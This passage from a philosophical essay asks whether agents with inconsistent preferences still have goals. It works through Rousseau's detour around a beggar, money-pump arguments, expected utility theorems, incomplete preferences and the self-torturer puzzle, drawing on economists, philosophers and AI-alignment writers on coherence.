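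Rousseau's detour looks worse on some of these accounts than on others. He had talked to the boy often enough to know what the boy needed, so he would have learned little by going back. But the boy lost a friendly listener as well as a coin, which matters if Paytas is right.

The more often Rousseau met the boy, the more the meeting felt like a duty and the less he enjoyed it. His experience doesn't fit Kant's assumption that we can hardly help feeling sympathy once we are close to suffering. If Kant had sent him back to the corner, Rousseau might have come to resent the child. The two philosophers agreed about virtue, however. Rousseau writes that we show virtue only by overcoming our inclinations when duty requires it, not by following a kind one, and that nobody in the world was worse at this than he was.

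A duty not to avoid the poor makes sense only if avoiding them is something people do and could stop doing. Nobody has a duty not to sneeze, for example, because sneezing is a reflex. If Rousseau's detour was also a reflex until the day he noticed it and laughed, he became answerable for it only then.

### Whose goal does the detour serve?

Rousseau believed that doing good was the truest happiness a human heart could feel, yet without knowing why, he was walking out of his way to avoid an easy chance to do some. If that means he was divided, we have to ask which part of him had the goal of avoiding the boy.

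Economists often divide a person into different selves at different times. *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory* (Ostapiuk, 2022) gives a standard example. Most people would rather have $105 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but they would also rather have $100 today than $105 tomorrow. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the $100.

In 1955, Robert Strotz described two things a person can do if he foresees such a change. He can bind himself in advance, or he can choose the best of the plans he will actually carry out. A walker at the gate might most want to go straight on and refuse the boy, but know that he will soften when he sees the crutches. Since he would not carry out a plan to refuse, he compares giving with the detour, and takes the detour. Unlike the pedestrian in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, he changes his preferences on the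 way.

The economist Thomas Schelling collected cases in which people restrict their own freedom, such as a drinker who doesn't want anyone to give him his car keys. He doubted that we can always say which of a person's selves should be in charge. In a film of *Moby Dick*, Captain Ahab begs the crew not to burn the stump of his leg, but they hold him down while the blacksmith does it, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling points out that by then Ahab is no longer in pain, so his gratitude does not settle whether the pain was worth it.

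Ostapiuk, following the philosopher Richard Holton, thinks that we can often choose between the selves by asking what the person intended. That helps with the drinker, who has decided not to drive, but not with Rousseau's detour, because Rousseau had resolved neither to keep giving to the boy nor to avoid him.

A walker who plans around his own sympathy clearly has goals. He would not restrict his own later choices unless he wanted something that he expected to give up later. But he wants different things at the gate and at the stall, and neither desire should obviously take priority. This describes Rousseau well when he deliberately held back from a good deed, but less well when he turned off at the gate without a plan.

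The economist Bryan Caplan is more skeptical of inner conflict. Alexander (2009), in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, quotes his argument that much talk about self-control is merely what people feel they ought to say. A man who has lost his wife and children through drink may prefer drink to his family. He can go on drinking whatever he says, but he gets some pity if he says he was a fool and horrified looks if he says he likes whisky better. Caplan might similarly say that Rousseau's route shows he wanted some peace, and that his praise of kindness was good manners.

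Alexander's readers discuss Caplan's test of imagining a gun held to the person's head. If the threat would make him stop, then on Caplan's reasoning he was able to stop all along and was doing what he preferred. One reader objected that a man with a broken foot could also climb the stairs at gunpoint. The test helps distinguish an action from a seizure, but it can't be used to identify Rousseau's reason for avoiding the stall, because a gun would have got him past it whether he was acting out of selfishness, dread or habit.

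On Caplan's view, the walker still has goals, and they conflict less. But if actions show what people really want, then Rousseau's gifts early in the summer count as much as his detours, so either he wanted both things or his wants changed. Rousseau is also unlike the drinker, who hides his preference for fear of disgrace, because Rousseau admits that he dodged a lame child, that his kindness was no virtue and that he had done very little good.

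Alexander argues that Caplan's theory is equivalent to the ordinary one. On the ordinary theory, the drinker wants to stop, but something unconscious takes over his actions. On Caplan's, he wants to drink, but his conscious mind misreports what he wants. In both cases the conscious mind determines what he says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. The theories differ only over which preference to call real. Alexander sides with the conscious mind because it can reason, can consider morality and has experiences.

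The two theories are equivalent only if Caplan grants that the drinker believes what he says. If the drinker were lying, we would expect him to drop the act when he is alone. Alexander reports that he has tried to stop procrastinating with techniques he never told anyone about, and notes that dieters do not start eating cupcakes as soon as nobody is looking. This is evidence against the cruder version of Caplan's theory, in which the drinker is lying, so the disagreement with that version is about more than wording.

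On Alexander's account, the walker has at least two goals, one that he professes and one that he acts on. We may decide which of them deserves our sympathy, but he still has both. Rousseau's example also shows that the two need not stay opposed. When he discovered his hidden motive, he largely came to endorse it, and he spent much of the chapter defending his dislike of obligation.

Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) offers a more elaborate picture, of an agent with an unconscious "master", which wants health, sex, status and power, and a conscious "slave", which chooses the actions. The master can reward or punish the slave and change what it cares about. The slave doesn't know this, so its interests seem to change for no reason, much as Rousseau's pleasure turned into a duty "I know not how". In Rousseau's case, the master might have withdrawn the pleasure because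 giving small change to a lame boy brought no status.

Wei Dai then asks whose preferences we should count. If we treat the agent as a whole, the master's aims look like the final values and the slave's look instrumental. We could count only the slave, because it is the conscious one, but its preferences depend on when we ask. Or we could look for a compromise, though Wei Dai is not sure what would justify one. The agent has goals under every answer, but only because Wei Dai built them into the model, so the model cannot show that Rousseau had any.

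The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that consistent preferences lie behind people's inconsistent choices. They criticise a common approach in behavioural economics, which they call "preference purification". It treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what people would have chosen with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. They argue that this assumes each of us contains a perfectly rational agent whom our faulty psychology prevents from acting on its preferences. Suppose a diner takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even if he were fully attentive and self-controlled, he might have no settled preference between them, because good reasoning does not require one.

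To purify Rousseau's preferences, we would have to remove his suspicion of plots, his ignorance of his own motives and perhaps his self-confessed laziness. Without these, he might prefer giving to being free, or the reverse, or his answer might still depend on whether the boy had just called him by name. He could want the boy to be happy, and want to owe nobody anything, without an inner ranking that fixed how much of one was worth how much of the other. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden give us a reason to doubt that such a ranking exists, but their criticism does not show that Rousseau wanted nothing. To conclude that, we would still need the no-goals step.

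## A trader who goes in circles

Rousseau's wants changed over a summer, and the pedestrian cared whether the beggar had asked him, so we could describe both without contradiction. To test the no-goals step, we need someone whose preferences do conflict. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), describes an agent who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple.

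The trader holds all three preferences at once. He doesn't care how he came by a fruit, which others he turned down or what day it is, so describing his options in more detail won't turn his circular preferences into a ranking. We assigned utilities to the pedestrian's options, but we can't do the same for the fruits, because the apple's utility would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

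### The money pump

The trader has an apple and €5 when he meets a dealer who charges 10 cents for a swap.

| Trade | He gives up | He gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 10 cents | Quince | €4.90 |
| 2 | Quince and 10 cents | Pear | €4.80 |
| 3 | Pear and 10 cents | Apple | €4.70 |

He accepts each trade because he prefers the new fruit enough to pay 10 cents for the swap. After three trades he has an apple again and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer has the same fruit as before. After sixteen rounds he has an apple and 20 cents. Two more swaps leave him with a pear and no money, although he started with €5 and an apple, which he prefers to a pear.

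This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave him with what he started with and less money. It would fail if the trader never preferred one fruit to another enough to pay for a swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another does so by some margin, however small, and would give up something to get it.

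Gustafsson's own example shows how a sensible person could have circular preferences. An academic in 1955 is choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious post when two salaries are $500 apart, but the better-paid one when they are $1,000 apart. The dean charges him a $20 bribe for each change to the contract, and after three changes the academic has his original offer back and is $60 poorer. His preferences go in a circle because he wants both money and prestige and weighs them differently in different comparisons, so it would be odd to say that he has no goals.

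The simple pump works only on someone who treats each offer as if it were the last. Suppose the trader knows that the dealer plans these three trades and will leave at the first refusal. He can then work backwards. If he held the pear, he would pay to get the apple, so taking the pear would leave him with an apple and 30 cents less than he started with. He would rather stop at the quince. So he makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid 10 cents for a fruit he prefers to the one he had.

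Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump is unconvincing, because losing money to somebody who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. He therefore uses another pump, which works even if the trader knows the whole plan. The dealer makes up to three offers, and leaves when the trader accepts one:

1. He pays 10 cents and keeps his apple.
2. He swaps his apple for a pear.
3. He swaps his apple for a quince.

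If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers a quince to an apple. So at the second offer he would be choosing between a pear and a quince, and he would take the pear. At the first offer, he can either pay 10 cents and keep his apple or end up with a pear. He prefers the apple even with 10 cents less, so he pays. But he could have kept his apple without paying by refusing all three offers.

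The payment makes sense given what the trader would do later. Gustafsson blames the trader's circular preferences, because they are why he can't count on himself to refuse. However, the argument assumes that the trader judges each offer only by what can still happen. If he could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and keep to that decision, he would lose nothing. Gustafsson rejects this way out, but the pump still depends on how an agent plans as well as on what he prefers.

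### What the expected utility theorems prove

The trader's preferences are about fruit he is certain to get. Most choices involve some risk, and decision theorists usually hold that a rational agent then maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The best-known argument for this is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, each of which gives every possible result some probability. The agent's preferences have to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions:

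- Independence: if he prefers X to Y, he also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when he gets Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if he prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better to him than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that he finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

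Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o),

where p(o) and q(o) are the probabilities of the result o in X and in Y.

Suppose a woman prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to nothing. We can set the utility of an apple at 10 and of nothing at 0. If she is indifferent between a pear and a 60 per cent chance of an apple, the utility of a pear is 6. We can predict that she would rather have a 50 per cent chance of an apple, which is worth 5, than an 80 per cent chance of a pear, which is worth 4.8.

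The trader's preferences violate transitivity, so no utility function represents them. But the theorem doesn't show whether he will lose money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this point in *There are no coherence theorems*, which reviews the results that writers on AI have cited as proof that agents must maximise expected utility or suffer avoidable losses. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from his preferences, but it doesn't show whether he can be exploited. The complete class theorem does concern avoidable losses, but it assumes that agents' preferences are already complete and transitive. Showing that incoherence leads to loss requires a money-pump argument, which Thornley does not count as a theorem because it relies on assumptions that may be false.

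Much of the recent debate comes from people who study the risks of advanced AI. They want to know whether a very capable machine would have to act as if it maximised a utility function, and whether it would therefore pursue goals that could conflict with ours. The same logic applies to people, such as a man trading an apple.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that agents who avoid needless losses behave as if they had a consistent utility function. In his example, Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades her eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two. According to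 Yudkowsky, whenever no set of relative values fits a person's trades, that person could have rearranged the trades to get more of some fruit without having less of any other.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose Robert spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. No price per life fits both decisions, and by swapping them he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left over. If Robert can't save more lives by moving money around, we can treat him as if he had put a price on a life, though this is only roughly true when some options are too big for what is left of his budget. Yudkowsky stresses that Robert need not have such a number in mind. He may find the idea of pricing a life repellent, and just keep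 adjusting his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else.

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that its agents already want something. Alice has done badly only if she wants apples, and Robert only if he wants to save lives. If incoherent people had no goals, neither of them could have wasted anything. So his argument gives people with goals a reason to be coherent, but it is not evidence that incoherent people lack goals.

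### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects to inferring goals from coherence. He shows how to construct, for any agent, a utility function that the agent maximises whatever it does. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. U(h, a) is 1 if the agent would do a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and would have scored 0 for any other action.

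The trader is a perfect maximiser by this recipe. After he has swapped an apple for a quince and the quince for a pear, buying an apple scores 1 and keeping the pear scores 0. He scores 1 on every trade until he has lost all his money to the dealer.

Shah concludes that an agent can maximise a utility function without having goals in any ordinary sense. This doesn't directly refute the no-goals step, which claims that an agent can't have goals without being coherent. But his recipe is also the most general form of the objection that anyone can look consistent, and if we allow it, the no-goals step never applies to anyone. To use that step, we have to limit what can count as an outcome.

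Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers two extreme definitions of an outcome, as a whole history of the world or as its state at one moment. He discusses a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are histories, the traveller may simply like round trips, and no behaviour can count as incoherent.

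If outcomes are momentary states, the trader seems to have wasted $150. But Ngo thinks limiting outcomes to momentary states rules out many ordinary goals. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether she has succeeded. Someone else may want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Pedestrians who care about keeping promises or repaying favours also care about more than the present moment.

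The traveller doesn't return to exactly the same state either, because he is older and remembers the journey. We normally ignore such differences. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, Ngo would take it as evidence that your preferences are incoherent, even though you now remember refusing. But no theorem determines which differences to ignore. Ngo concludes that it would be better to talk about goal-directed behaviour and admit that judging it is partly subjective. He later said he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the broad argument.

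We avoided this problem with the trader by stipulating that he doesn't care about his memories or the order of his trades. Somebody who only watched him could not be sure of this. So to call him incoherent, we need to know something about what he wants. Sen argued the same about the dinner guest and the last apple.

### Conflict inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an observer can make sense of any behaviour, but denies that this makes the agent coherent. Her example is two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple enjoy sitting there. The other couple can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will let the other choose. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second couple have a reason to settle their disagreement and will probably drive off once they do.

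Her other example is a software assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than he would have had for $5. Perhaps the assistant just likes agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have more money and a better membership, and weights these aims differently in different comparisons, then it has a reason to change by its own standards.

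Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans will waste much of its effort undoing what it has just done. Similarly, an agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one, and sometimes fifteen, would probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it has made so far.

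On this account, incoherence makes an agent worse at pursuing its goals but doesn't remove those goals. The couple are stuck because they both care where they go, and they would have nothing to argue about if neither did.

Grace does not know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate expected utility theory in well-known ways. According to an AI Impacts page written mainly by Grace, an agent that reformed its preferences would have to notice the problem, stand to lose enough to bother, be able to change its preferences, and see the loss as a reason to change them.

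The trader might not meet the last condition. Each swap was an improvement by his own preferences, so he could conclude that losing 30 cents is good because it is the sum of three improvements. His preference for more money over less is only one of several, and it is not obvious why it should override the others, even though we want to tell him that his reasoning is backwards.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the money-pump argument fails if preferences between outcomes are the only standard. The argument seems convincing because we have more basic desires in mind, such as wanting money, which explain why the result is bad. But if we judge the trader by these desires, he has other ways to protect himself. He could keep his circular preferences and refuse to act on one of them at the crucial moment, or change one for an afternoon. Thoma thinks the argument requires people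 to give up circular preferences only if they also want to be disposed to choose the same way at different times and in different situations.

If she is right, the pump leaves the trader worse off only because he wants something apart from his comparisons of fruit. A defender of the no-goals step could reply that the trader has goals about money, where his preferences are coherent, and none about fruit. But that claim is much weaker than saying he wants nothing. It also isn't clearly true that he has no goals about fruit, because AI Impacts' agent prefers having any of the three fruits to having none.

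### Gaps instead of circles

A ranking can also fail because it has gaps. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her choose the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical piles of money would make her choose that pile.

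Such a person can lose money too. Suppose she swaps the egg for the album, then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar. Her preferences allow both trades, and she ends up with the egg she started with and one dollar less. But her preferences don't require her to make either trade, whereas the fruit trader would be acting against his preferences if he refused one of his.

Thornley suggests that the trader can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg, she can't accept the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album. She doesn't mind, because she never preferred that offer to the album. Thornley argues that if her preferences contain no circles, and she knows which offers are coming and can plan ahead, the policy will never make her act against a preference.

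The same policy would stop the fruit trader after his first swap, because someone who has given up an apple may not take a pear. But he would have to turn down the pear even though he prefers it to the quince he holds. The policy doesn't override any preference if someone's preferences merely have gaps, but if they form a circle, it works by overriding one of them.

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agents choose among the plans they find acceptable, and avoid any plan that was worse than another when both were available. If their preferences contain no circle that includes a strict preference, they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

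One worry is that such an agent would gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences. Once it has chosen the album over the egg, the policy limits what it can do next, and after enough choices it might behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to choose either. He also proves that some gaps remain however many choices the agent makes. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought the proposal merely has the agent fill in the gaps at the beginning instead.

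Gustafsson has a different objection. He argues that an irrational series of choices must include at least one irrational choice, unless the fault lies in the agent's beliefs or preferences. Paying a dollar for an egg you already had is irrational, yet each swap seems fine by itself, so he blames the gap in the agent's preferences. Thornley's policy avoids this conclusion by making an earlier refusal count against a later choice, but Gustafsson thinks that only what can still happen should count. Thornley does not need to settle what rationality requires, because he is asking what capable agents would do, and they would have good reason to adopt the policy.

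Philosophers also disagree about how people with gaps in their preferences should choose under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and the left box also contains a dollar. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend a principle that favours the left box, because it offers the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar. On the rival principle, she may take either box, because whichever way the coin landed, she would not prefer what is in the left box to what is in the right.

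A gap in the pedestrian's preferences need not make him easy to exploit. If he can't rank giving his coin to the beggar against giving it to the busker, he could give it to either without wasting anything, provided he doesn't then pay to undo his choice.

### Do people lose money this way?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. They found 107 articles in their search for studies of money pumps and circular preferences, none of which showed that anyone had been repeatedly exploited because of circular preferences among three or more options.

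In a preference reversal, people rank two things differently depending on how a researcher asks. In a classic experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, one bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The other offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

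A dealer can profit from inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman prefers ticket A to ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. The dealer sells her B for $5, lets her swap it for A, and buys A back for $3. She now has no ticket and is $2 poorer.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, but only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. People in those four experiments mostly learned fast. In one, the share of reversals started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of trading, and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, a group with no limit on the number of trades went from 55 reversals to one after three trades. The results of a third were less clear. Trading reduced the average cost of a reversal by 39 per cent but did not make reversals less frequent.

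This is weaker evidence that incoherence is harmless than it may seem, because almost nobody had tested for the cost, and people in these experiments learned because they were losing money. When nobody exploited the participants, reversals became rarer with practice in several experiments, but not in one that used real money over six rounds. So people may stay incoherent for a long time if they lose little by it or don't notice the loss, which fits Grace's view of when an agent would reform. The fact that people stopped the dealer from taking their money also counts against the no-goals step, because people who wanted nothing would have had no reason to do so.

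Competition between dealers can protect even a trader who never learns. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even when their preferences are non-standard. If our dealer charges 10 cents for a swap that costs her nothing, another dealer can charge 9, and a third can charge 8. Once the price reaches zero, the trader loses only time by going in circles. This example only illustrates the idea, because the theorem concerns people whose preferences may be inconsistent over time, whereas the trader's preferences conflict at a single moment.

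Laibson and Yariv note that a monopolist could exploit the same consumers. In an earlier version of the paper, they find that when trading is costly, people are likely to fall for a series of losing trades only if they are wrong about how they will behave later. A trader who knows he'll want his apple back is safer than one who is surprised by each new craving.

### A toll on the pedestrian

The pedestrian may look easy for a dealer to exploit, since he goes to the effort of crossing the street to avoid a beggar he could simply refuse. Suppose a woman who owns a passage between two streets learns of this habit. She posts a second beggar on the far pavement, so that crossing no longer helps, and charges a toll for the passage.

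Earlier, we scored how bad each choice was for the pedestrian, with 1 for crossing the street, 2 for giving and 5 for refusing. If he would pay 50 cents to avoid each unit, and walking through the passage is no trouble, he now has these options.

| What he does | Cost to him |
|---|---|
| Takes the passage at a toll of 80 cents | €0.80 |
| Stays on the street and gives | €1.00 |
| Stays on the street and refuses | €2.50 |

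He takes the passage and pays her €200 over 250 working days. She is plainly exploiting him, because each morning he is 30 cents worse off than when he could cross the street to get away.

But this isn't a money pump. A victim of a money pump pays for something he could have kept for free. The fruit trader could have kept his apple and his money by refusing every offer. If the pedestrian refuses to pay the toll, he meets a beggar, because the owner of the passage took away his quiet walk before she offered to sell it back. She could do the same to someone with coherent preferences by hiring a trumpeter to play under his window and charging him for silence.

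If we count only who ends up with the coin, the toll does work like a money pump. The pedestrian could keep the coin for free by refusing, but he pays 80 cents to keep it because he knows he would give it away if asked. Similarly, the trader paid the dealer 10 cents to keep himself from swapping his apple for a pear. But Gustafsson's rule for describing outcomes is close to Broome's, which lets us distinguish keeping the coin unasked from keeping it after a refusal.

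The amount she can charge him is also limited. If the toll rises above €1, he will give to the beggar instead. If his guilt at refusing fades to the equivalent of 75 cents, he won't pay more than that. A neighbour with another passage could undercut her, and wouldn't have to pay for the second beggar. The pedestrian could also decide never to pay, because paying encourages her to post more beggars, and this would be as coherent as paying.

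The trader would have a money pump only if the pedestrian's preferences went in a circle when we describe the outcomes as he sees them. Suppose he would rather cross the street than give, rather give than refuse, and rather refuse than cross, and each preference is worth more than 10 cents to him. There is only the original beggar, and the trader sells binding arrangements at the corner. The pedestrian starts with an arrangement to cross. He pays 10 cents to change it to refusing, 10 cents to change that to giving, and 10 cents to change that back to crossing. He is now 30 cents poorer and has the same arrangement he started with. The original pedestrian would turn down the first change, because refusing is the option he likes least.

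A man whose preferences depended on which side of the street he was on could lose money in a similar way. When he is on the beggar's side, he dreads the beggar and pays to cross. Once across, he feels ashamed and pays to come back, and then the dread returns. If he gets nothing he values from the trips and could have stayed where he was, he is paying to go in circles. He would be safer if he knew this about himself, because he could see that the first payment would only lead to the second.

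Either man could reasonably complain that he had wasted money he wanted for something else.

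## The self-torturer: a clear aim without a consistent ranking

A defender of the no-goals step could dismiss the trader as muddled because his tastes in fruit are peculiar. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes someone whose preferences are also circular, although each one seems sensible.

In Quinn's example, a man wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he can turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, or leave it alone, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but he can feel it between settings that are further apart. At the start of each week he can try out the settings before the dial returns to where it was, so he knows that at the high settings he would gladly give up his whole fortune to be back at 0. *The Problem of Self-Torture*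 (White, 2015) points out that the pain need not be extreme at any one moment to ruin his life, because it never stops.

His preferences can form a circle over just a few settings of the dial. Suppose he can't feel a difference of one or two steps but can just feel a difference of three, and wouldn't accept that much extra pain for life for less than $50,000.

| He compares | Extra money at the higher setting | Extra pain he can feel | He prefers |
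|---|---|---|---|
| 700 and 701 | $10,000 | None | 701 |
| 701 and 702 | $10,000 | None | 702 |
| 702 and 703 | $10,000 | None | 703 |
| 700 and 703 | $30,000 | A little, for life | 700 |

No ranking fits these four preferences, but the self-torturer only needs to like money and dislike pain to have them. Unlike the victim of a money pump, he never returns to where he started, and he gets richer with every step.

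Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. One more bite won't make us look fatter, but many bites will. White passes a doughnut shop on the way to the train and reasons that one doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account. This is true however many doughnuts he has already eaten.

### Planning where to stop

Quinn advises the man to choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. To choose one, the man can compare settings that are far enough apart for him to be sure which he prefers. In White's illustration, the man considers only 0, 50, 100 and so on. He prefers 300 to every lower setting on this list, but prefers one of the lower settings to 350, so he plans to stop at 300.

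When he reaches setting 300, setting 301 feels the same and pays $10,000 more. Quinn holds that he should still follow the plan because it was reasonable and he had foreseen everything that has happened, including his wish to go one step further. On this view, it can be rational to act against a preference.

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives another reason to keep to the plan. If the man abandons it at 300, he should expect to abandon any later plan too, and to end up at 1,000, regretting it. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has no reason to expect this. Suppose he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. He is $10,000 richer and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what he did wrong.

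White objects that plans can't explain what is wrong with going all the way. A man who never plans, and simply assumes he will stop in time, may end up in agony at 1,000. He has clearly made a mistake, though he hasn't broken a plan. We could blame him for not planning, but he would have avoided the main mistake if he had stopped in time without a plan.

White suggests that the self-torturer should choose as if he had planned ahead. He may turn the dial only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. We rarely have to imagine such plans, because we seldom know far enough ahead which choices we will face. White could not have planned last week exactly how long to spend on today's email. But the self-torturer knows from the first day what he will be offered every week.

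### Whether the steps really cost nothing

Other philosophers think the man's preferences are mistaken. Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that he can detect the extra pain indirectly. In the short series of settings above, he can't tell 702 from 703 by comparing them with each other, but he can by comparing each with 700. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, since otherwise all the settings would feel the same.

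Arntzenius and McCarthy imagine that the self-torturer tries the settings many times, in different orders, and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent of the time. He then has evidence that the second hurts slightly more on average, and should weigh this against the $10,000. As he gets richer, another $10,000 will matter less to him, and at some point it won't be worth the extra pain.

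Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, trace preferences like the self-torturer's to a habit of deciding by similarity. Roughly, he treats two similar pains as equal and chooses the option that pays more. They argue that rational people revise such preferences once they see what acting on them leads to. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this, because we can see what his preferences lead to and still not know which of them to change.

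In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson compares the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but if we keep taking grains, we eventually have only five, which are not a heap. Most philosophers conclude that one of the grains did make the difference, even if it is vague which one.

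In Elson's numerical model of a precise self-torturer, each turn of the dial brings 5 units of utility from money, while the disutility of the pain grows by about a third per setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain, so it is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.8, so he should stop at ten. By setting 16 he is worse off than at the start. Real preferences are less exact, so across a range of settings it will be vague whether he should stop. Elson thinks he should simply pick a setting in that range.

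If Elson is right, the man has a single ranking that is vague in the middle, and he only seems to prefer every next step. His preferences would then not be circular, so his case could not test the no-goals step.

Tenenbaum and Raffman have two good replies to this kind of solution. They first imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at whichever setting the self-torturer should stop. In their version of the puzzle, each step of the dial pays $100,000, and researchers offer Barry the same sum for a single injection that will make his pain worse by an amount he can't feel. Surely he may accept. But if the next step on the dial isn't worth taking, it seems Barry should refuse, because the pain and the money are the same as the self-torturer's. Elson's model avoids this problem most easily if each step hurts noticeably more, and he grants that steps nobody can feel are a problem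 for every view, including his.

In their second reply, Tenenbaum and Raffman replace the pain with a risk. Suppose each cigarette has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer, regardless of how many a person has smoked before. A smoker might accept that risk for the pleasure of one cigarette, but not the 63 per cent risk that comes with 10,000 of them. Since each cigarette offers the same pleasure and at most the same added risk, there is no particular cigarette at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure. If his tastes are stable, then under standard theory he should smoke every cigarette or none, unless he is exactly indifferent. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is perfectly reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

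Philosophers still disagree about whether circular preferences can be rational. *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) is a recent contribution to that debate.

### Aims that no single step defeats

Tenenbaum and Raffman start from the man's two aims, which are to live relatively free of pain and to make a good deal of money. The first aim is vague, because no exact amount of pain separates a life relatively free of it from one that isn't. Enough turns of the dial will defeat this aim, even though no single turn does.

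They think most of our aims are like this. Suppose you are writing a book and spend a Sunday afternoon on the porch with the newspaper. At four o'clock you could read one more article, which you would enjoy more than writing, and still finish the book. But if you put off writing every time this was true, you would never finish the book.

This differs from having to buy milk on the way home when you will pass seven shops. You can skip any of them, but if you have skipped the first six, you must stop at the seventh. With the book, there is no particular minute in which you have to write, however many you have already skipped.

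According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, if your aim is vague, you are therefore required to do enough over time to achieve it, and permitted to work on it at particular moments even when you would prefer to do something else. The self-torturer is permitted to refuse the money at some point even though he prefers the next setting. He is rational if he ends up with an acceptable combination of money and pain, even if there is no best one. If he goes to 1,000, his series of choices is irrational, though none of the individual choices is.

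This explains why his memory matters. Suppose he forgot each step, believed that an old injury was causing his pain, and did not expect another offer. We would not call him irrational if he ended up at 1,000, because each time he thought he was making a single choice, whereas the real self-torturer knows that he is making a series of them.

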